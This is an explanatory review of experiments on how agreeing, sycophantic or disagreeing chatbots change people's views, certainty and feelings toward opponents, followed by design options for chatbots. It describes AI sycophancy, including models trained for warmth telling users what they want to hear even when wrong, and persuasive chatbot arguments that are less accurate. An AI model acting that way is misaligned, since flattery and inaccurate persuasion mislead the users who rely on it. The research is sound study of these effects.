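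People who talked with the more sycophantic chatbot heard fewer reasons against their leaning and stayed closer to it, so in a sense they missed a chance to doubt it. But the ordinary chatbot would have supplied those reasons, while the Saarland explanation is about doubts that people would have come up with themselves. The more sycophantic chatbot doesn't seem to have reduced those doubts, since people's views moved no less than they did without a chat.

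Conlon and Schwardmann's no-chat group, however, just went on to the next screen, while the Saarland essay writers spent their time building a case against their own opinion. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study therefore had no such reflection to interrupt. To test the Saarland explanation with these tasks, researchers would have to ask some people to write down the reasons against their leaning before choosing, and give others a chatbot that answers each reason.

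The kind of decision may matter too. One task asked people to rate a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 percent inflation, a political question but not one people already identify with. Many others were about investments, forecasts or games with small sums of money. Conlon and Schwardmann think sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters tied to people's identities, and they cite the studies of politics and personal conflict as suggestive evidence. They summarize the political results cautiously, saying that ordinary models had no effect in Rathje and colleagues' study and that explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable ones "sometimes shift reported attitudes".

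### Agreement from an ally or an opponent

People's reaction to agreement may depend on who seems to be agreeing. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and write their position on it. A language model summarised each position, and participants could correct the summary before rating how much they agreed with it. They then had up to four exchanges with GPT-4.1, which presented itself as a supporter of their own party or the other one and either agreed or disagreed with them.

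Afterwards they rated the same summary again. Neither agreement nor disagreement made people's own positions noticeably more or less extreme. Their feelings about the parties did change:

| Chatbot | Change in the gap between warmth toward own party and warmth toward the other party, relative to an agreeing chatbot from own party |
|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 points |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 points |
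| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 points |

Before the conversation the gap averaged 47.5 points, so these reductions are 6 to 11 percent. An opponent who agreed made people warmer toward the other party, while an ally who disagreed mainly made them cooler toward their own. The differences in warmth were gone when 1,627 of the participants answered a follow-up survey at least four weeks later.

These results suggest another reason why, at Saarland, people who argued the other side warmed to their opponents less than people who argued their own. If a chatbot playing an acquaintance at a party says it favours postal voting, a Democrat who also favours it may well assume the acquaintance is a Democrat too. The Democrat then has no opponent to warm to, whether the chatbot seems knowledgeable or ignorant. In Kim and colleagues' data, the corresponding comparison is between an agreeing ally and a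 disagreeing opponent, and the opponent did reduce the gap in warmth. That result is shaky, though, because it disappeared when the researchers included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

The experiment is weaker evidence on whether agreement hardens positions than its size suggests. People rated a summary of their own words that they had just approved, so most of them must have agreed with it strongly from the start, which left little room for an agreeing chatbot to strengthen their agreement. A disagreeing chatbot had plenty of room to weaken it but didn't, perhaps because people are reluctant to back away from something they have just written, or because a chatbot that speaks for a party is less persuasive than one that seems neutral. The experiment also had no group without a conversation, so comparing the four chatbots would not have revealed a shift that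 was the same for all of them.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, the small study mentioned earlier, had the opposite problem with its measure. Its participants told a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 whether they agreed that economic growth can help environmental protection. The researchers recorded only whether people agreed, disagreed or had no clear stance, and whether that changed, so someone who went from mild to passionate support would count as unchanged. This measure cannot detect hardening, but it can detect whether agreement makes people less likely to change their minds.

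There was no sign that it did. About a third of people changed their opinion after either the agreeing or the balanced chatbot, compared with 59 percent after the disagreeing one. But with fewer than 30 people in each group, the true figure for the agreeing chatbot could be anywhere from about 22 percentage points below that for the balanced one to 27 points above it. According to the paper's summary table, the disagreeing chatbot changed significantly more minds than the agreeing one, but the text of the results reports no significant difference, which fits the counts.

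After talking to the chatbot, participants discussed the topic with a person who kept disagreeing with them and gradually worked toward a consensus. Those who had used the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement with this person in 49 percent of the exchanges, compared with 39 percent after the balanced chatbot and 31 percent after the disagreeing one. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the agreeing chatbot had made people more stubborn. However, they may only have copied the chatbot's agreeable style without reconsidering their views.

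### Why the results differ

An agreeing chatbot might remove an occasion for someone to doubt their view, make that view more extreme, or make them surer of it. Different studies address different effects.

| Study | What the agreeing chatbot was up against | Result | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | a critical reply | people surer they were right and less willing to make amends | surer; lost occasion to doubt, but only relative to criticism |
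| Rathje and colleagues | a chat about pets | views slightly more extreme and more certain | more extreme; surer |
| Sevi and Mekik | a non-political or neutral chat | no detectable gain in confidence | surer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | no chat | choices closer together, or unchanged with extra sycophancy | more extreme; lost occasion to doubt; surer |
| Kim and colleagues | chatbots that disagreed or spoke for the other party | no difference in people's own positions | more extreme |
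| *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* | a balanced or a disagreeing chatbot | about as many changes of opinion as with the balanced one | lost occasion to doubt |

The results conflict partly because the studies used different comparison groups. An agreeing chatbot looks most harmful when compared with a critical one, because the difference also includes the effect of the criticism. Compared with a chat about something else, it looks slightly harmful or harmless. Compared with no chat, an ordinary chatbot looks helpful, and a more sycophantic one makes little difference to people's choices.

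A chatbot's agreement could plausibly affect willingness to apologise more than opinions about policy. When someone asks about a quarrel with a flatmate, the chatbot usually has only that person's account, so it can't report what the flatmate would have said. The user also has a motive for wanting to be in the right, since it means not having to apologise. On a policy question such as postal voting, the arguments on both sides are public, and even a chatbot that leans toward the user will often mention some of the opposing ones.

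People can also become more certain while their position becomes less extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, for example, made less extreme choices but were surer of them. Similarly, a supporter of postal voting might leave a chat favouring it a little less strongly, with a few safeguards in mind, and feel more confident in that position than in the old one. A study that measured only certainty might count this as hardening, even though the person has reconsidered.

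The limits of the rating scale may also explain part of what Sevi and Mekik found. Suppose a person rates their confidence in a view at 85 out of 100. A chatbot can raise it by at most 15 points but lower it by up to 85. In any sample of people with firm opinions, weakening a view will therefore look easier than strengthening it. This can't fully explain why their results differ from those of Rathje and colleagues, who found increases on gun control and other issues where many Americans already hold firm views. It also doesn't explain the results on choices. In most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, people who had no chat chose options well away from the ends of the scale, so a sycophantic chatbot had plenty of room to make choices more extreme.

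The remaining conflict is about certainty on political issues, where two fairly large experiments with similar comparison groups got different results. Even if Rathje and colleagues are right, a chatbot instructed to validate people shifts their certainty by only about 4 points.

### Apparent knowledge

None of these studies varied how expert the agreeing chatbot seemed, though some come close. Perceived expertise is the part of the Saarland explanation that most needs testing.

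In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments with imagined conflicts, half the participants believed that the reply came from a person and half that it came from an AI. This is one of the few tests of a source label on a message that supports the reader. People rated the source as more capable and more honest when they thought it was a person, but the label did not significantly change how much an affirming reply increased their belief that they were right. This result fits poorly with the idea that an agreeing source sways people because it seems knowledgeable.

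This is only weak evidence against that idea. The researchers changed the supposed author, not the author's expertise, and an anonymous person on the internet has no obvious expertise in quarrels. The test was also imprecise. Going by the published confidence intervals, the standard error for the difference between the two labels' effects was about 0.24 points. The experiment therefore had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.7 points, which is almost half the effect of agreement itself.

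Perceived objectivity gave a different result. In the same experiment, the more objective people thought the adviser was, the more its affirming replies strengthened their belief that they were right and reduced their willingness to make amends. This fits the idea that people treat support from a seemingly impartial adviser as evidence. But the researchers measured how objective the adviser seemed instead of varying it, so people may have called the adviser objective because they were glad to be told they were right.

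Participants in these experiments were not good at spotting agreement for its own sake. According to Stanford University (2026), they rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as objective equally often, perhaps because the sycophantic replies seldom told users outright that they were right and instead used neutral, academic-sounding language.

Rathje and colleagues' comparison of chatbots with and without facts may come closest to testing apparent knowledge, since a chatbot that supplies facts presumably seems better informed than one that just says it agrees. Only the chatbots with facts produced a difference in how extreme people's views were. But facts are also reasons, so, as in the Saarland research, we can't separate the effect of seeming knowledgeable from the effect of having better arguments.

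## What a chatbot can do to leave room for reconsidering

A developer can decide when a chatbot gives its opinion, whether it answers with a rebuttal or a question, how sure it sounds, and whether it tells people that it was told which side to argue. The mechanisms described so far suggest that each of these choices may affect whether people reconsider their views. Researchers have tested some of these choices, but mostly with chatbots that oppose the user.

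### Letting the user go first

The Saarland chatbot began by defending the participant's real opinion, before the participant had built a case against it. A chatbot could wait instead. Our supporter of postal voting would spend ten minutes collecting reasons against it before the chatbot replied. The tournament debaters also had time to build a case before hearing the other side, and an hour of rebuttal barely changed what they had come to believe.

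None of the chatbot experiments in this report varied who went first in this way. The closest evidence concerns people who write in favour of their own view, which might entrench it. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they believed and then give their evidence for it. Those who rated their belief just before giving the evidence averaged 82.5 out of 100, and those who rated it just after averaged 80.5, a difference that could easily be chance. So asking users for their sincere reasons first probably does little harm. We don't yet know whether it helps to have them start with the reasons against their view.

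### Questions and rebuttals

In the AI-guided reflection study, a chatbot that asked questions without taking a side left people readier to change their answers than writing on their own did. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel instead had chatbots argue against people and varied how they did it.

Their two experiments had 1,035 US participants. Each person rated their position on four issues: aid to Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. They wrote at least three sentences about the issue on which their view was most extreme, and GPT-4o-mini then argued against that view. One version was blunt. Another, the "listening" version, hedged, acknowledged the participant's points and ended each message with a question. A control group chatted about firefighters, and participants in every group knew they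 were talking to an AI.

The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, pooled over both experiments:

| Outcome | Listening chatbot compared with firefighter chat | Listening chatbot compared with blunt chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Less extreme position | 0.27 | no significant difference |
| Warmer feelings toward people who disagree | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Better opinion of their character | 0.31 | 0.31 |

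The blunt chatbot moderated people's positions just as much (d = 0.28 compared with the firefighter chat), but manner affected how people felt about their opponents. Judging from the two figures for warmth, the blunt chatbot left people about 0.3 standard deviations colder toward their opponents than the firefighter chat did, although it didn't lower their opinion of their opponents' character.

The listening chatbot also raised "intellectual humility" (d = 0.26). Participants rated statements such as "I am open to new information [on the issue] that might change my view", which comes closer to measuring reconsidering than anything in the Saarland questionnaire. Those who had used the listening chatbot were also more willing to talk with a person who disagreed with them than those who had used the blunt one (d = 0.29).

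Hruschka and Appel measured these results only immediately after the chat. In the first experiment, taken by itself, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their positions moderated (p = 0.236). Every political chatbot offered rebuttals, so the experiments don't show that questions work better than rebuttals. The first experiment also included a version that acknowledged people's points without asking questions, but the researchers saw no clear difference between it and the listening version and dropped it from the second experiment.

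Still, a chatbot can evidently contradict people and leave them more open. At Saarland, too, people who argued the other side reported more empathy after a discussion than after a debate.

Developers who want a chatbot that listens should be careful about training it to sound warm. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports that models trained this way were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, even when it was wrong. Hruschka and Appel gave their model written instructions instead of retraining it. The instructions included arguing against the participant, so the model had less opportunity to go from acknowledging a view to endorsing it.

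### How much conversation the opposing case needs

If a chatbot's replies interrupt people's own thinking, it would help to know how many replies are necessary. Costello and colleagues addressed this question in two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Earlier work had shown that a dialogue with an AI reduces such beliefs, and the researchers removed possible causes of this effect one at a time.

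| Version | Average fall in belief (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Full dialogue | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
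| Full dialogue | 14.6 |
| One message tailored to the person's belief | 11.8 |
| Chat about something unrelated | 1.4 |

A single message kept an estimated 79 percent of the full dialogue's effect (95 percent credible interval 58 to 101), so the back-and-forth contributed about a fifth of the effect and may have added nothing. A chatbot could make the case against a user's view once, in a message that addresses their stated reasons, and then leave them to think about it. That would avoid most of the interruption. The experiments don't show whether people would use that time to reconsider, because participants rated their belief again immediately.

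Removing facts and reasoning made by far the largest difference. Without them, the AI turned to stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and only 5.7 percent of people who had leaned toward believing the theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 16.5 percent after the ordinary dialogue. The instruction removed sources and logical argument along with facts, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most. In the transcripts, belief also fell further when the AI's first message relied more on evidence and credible sources. Rapport-building, a category that included Socratic questioning, made no detectable difference.

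Hruschka and Appel found that a friendlier manner improved people's feelings toward opponents without moving their positions any further. A developer who wants users to examine a claim should have the chatbot give them evidence against it. Acknowledgement and questions seem to do more to improve how users regard the people who disagree with them, and perhaps how open they feel.

The evidence against most conspiracy theories is overwhelming, which makes them an easy case in one respect, whereas a fair account of postal voting would include good points on both sides. *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots* (Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues, 2026) examines chatbots that present several viewpoints. People with strong conspiracy beliefs tended to respond well to them, as Dolan (2026) reports in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*.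 This is encouraging because people are unlikely to use a source they distrust, but they may trust a balanced chatbot without reconsidering their views.

### Sounding unsure, and admitting that a side was assigned

Hedged answers persuaded people less than plainly worded ones in Wu and colleagues' experiment. If hedged support is also less reassuring, a chatbot that points out weaknesses in the case for postal voting should leave supporters of postal voting more room for doubt. But the listening chatbot also hedged, and it moderated people's positions as much as the blunt one did, so hedging doesn't always make an argument less persuasive.

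Hedging helps only if it reflects the strength of the evidence. If a chatbot adds "I'm not sure" to everything, users can't tell a weak claim from a strong one, and they may not discount the weak ones on their own. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes research in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. The researchers suggest that options for verifying a claim may restore some scepticism.

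A chatbot could also say that it is defending postal voting because someone told it to, which would give users less reason to treat its opinion as evidence. The closest tests come from Costello and colleagues, who warned people in one version of their experiment that the AI would try to persuade them, and in another called the exchange a debate. Neither made a detectable difference. But with groups of about 130, the experiment could reliably detect only a change of at least six or seven points, more than half of the whole effect. The AI was also arguing against people's views, so they were presumably already wary. Someone hearing support for their own opinion may never have asked why the chatbot holds it, so they could learn more from the disclosure.

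Telling the supporter of postal voting that the chatbot's side is fixed could also backfire, since people argue less with an AI when they think it can't be persuaded. In the pilot studies that Tomaino describes, many people thought the AI's position was effectively hard-coded. The message might confirm that belief, and the supporter might then put less effort into the case against their own view. It might be better to say that the chatbot has been given a side for the exercise but will acknowledge good arguments. The chatbot would then have to do this without also conceding to bad ones.

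### What users think of a chatbot that disagrees

Companies also have to consider whether people will want to use such a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* raises the worry that people's preference for validation will make it hard to deploy AI that opens them up to new perspectives. But in a survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries, described in Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree*, 77 percent said they wished AI were better at providing alternative viewpoints and corrective information.

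Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared how people rated four versions of GPT-5.4-mini after using them. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. Two others were told to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly, and the ordinary version had no special instructions. Each of the 200 participants used one version to discuss three proposals: stricter social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The researchers separately tested how often each version gave a correct answer after a simulated user had repeatedly pushed a wrong one.

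| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Discussions in which people changed their opinion rating | Discussions in which confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

People liked the objective version least. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.78 points lower than the ordinary version for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Anyone choosing between the models by user ratings would have rejected the one that best resisted pressure to give wrong answers.

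The objective version may have made people doubt their views more often, since their confidence fell in nearly four times as many discussions as with the ordinary version. But that is a difference between roughly 20 and 5 discussions, out of about 150 per version, and the overall difference between the four versions was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). Confidence also fell fairly often with the strongly sycophantic version, which is hard to explain if agreement simply reassures people. Across the whole study, confidence rose by an average of about 0.4 points out of five.

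Neither sycophantic version earned significantly better ratings than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80 percent of the time on standard tests. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated their more sycophantic chatbot very slightly less useful than the ordinary one. A company would therefore lose little by removing exaggerated agreement, but it might lose some goodwill by making its chatbot more independent than today's ordinary models.

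How much goodwill a chatbot loses by disagreeing may depend on how it disagrees. Naveed and Fain changed agreement and tone together, so they can't say whether people minded the disagreement or the tone. Both of Hruschka and Appel's chatbots opposed the participant, but people were far more willing to talk again with the one that listened (d = 1.35, a very large difference for this field). Disagreement clearly need not put people off. However, their blunt chatbot was told to avoid any sign of openness, whereas Naveed and Fain's objective one was supposed to be respectful, so better manners might recover less goodwill there.

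### Developers' rules and a hard case

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models not to flatter users or change their stance just to agree with them. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic also rules out sycophancy and asks its Claude models to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and encourage independent thinking. Anthropic does not consider it dishonest for a model to argue a side on request, because this is a performance and not a sincere claim.

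Suppose our supporter of postal voting wants help arguing against it and asks a chatbot to play the opponent. The chatbot then has to defend postal voting, so by doing what the user asked, it argues eloquently for the user's real opinion, as it did at Saarland.

A rule against sycophancy doesn't prevent this, because the chatbot contradicts everything the user types and may not know what the user really thinks. A balance rule that required it to present both sides in every reply would make it a poor opponent. Aiming to encourage independent thinking is more useful, but that aim doesn't specify what the chatbot should do next.

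Whether a chatbot should play the opponent depends on why the user wants to practise arguing against postal voting. Someone preparing to debate its supporters needs a tough opponent, but someone testing their own view may be better served by a coach who asks for their reasons against postal voting, helps them strengthen the best ones and defends postal voting only at the end. The chatbot could ask which the user wants. If it plays the opponent, it could step out of the role afterwards, remind the user who chose the side it argued, and say which of their objections it could not answer well.

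A closing comment is unlikely to be enough by itself. The Saarland chatbot ended with one, and people who used it still reported less empathy than the essay writers. No one has tested whether a coach would do better, but researchers could add one to the Saarland task and compare it with the opponent and the solitary essay.

### Beliefs that should survive

Many beliefs are right, and a chatbot that makes people doubt them does harm. Hruschka and Appel raise a version of this objection to their own method. They see no point in moderating a debate when one side's position is racist, sexist or otherwise opposed to a democratic constitution. A chatbot that did so might persuade people that those who oppress a minority have a point. Hruschka and Appel chose issues where they thought moderation was reasonable, but their measure would have counted any move toward the middle as a success.

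The objection applies to facts as well. Suppose 90 of 100 people are right about something, and a chatbot argues against whatever each person believes and changes one mind in five. It corrects 2 of the 10 who were wrong and misleads 18 of the 90 who were right, so the number who are right falls from 90 to 74. To keep that number at 90, the chatbot would have to be nine times as likely to change the mind of someone who is wrong as of someone who is right.

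A chatbot should aim to help people revise their views when the evidence warrants it, rather than simply to revise them more often. A well-supported view can come through reconsideration unchanged. Results from Costello and colleagues are encouraging, since people's beliefs weakened far less when the AI offered no facts or reasoning.

People respond to what looks like evidence, and a chatbot can get its facts wrong. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes experiments in which arguments packed with information persuaded people most, but the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. Training a chatbot to make people reconsider as much as possible might therefore produce one that misleads them. Researchers could check for this by having the same chatbot challenge both true and false beliefs and counting how often people abandon each.

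Researchers can't make such a count for the whole question of postal voting, because the answer depends partly on how someone weighs easier access against other concerns. They could still check whether the supporter's factual beliefs have become more accurate and whether the supporter can state the best argument on the other side. A supporter who can do that has reconsidered postal voting, even if they still favour it.
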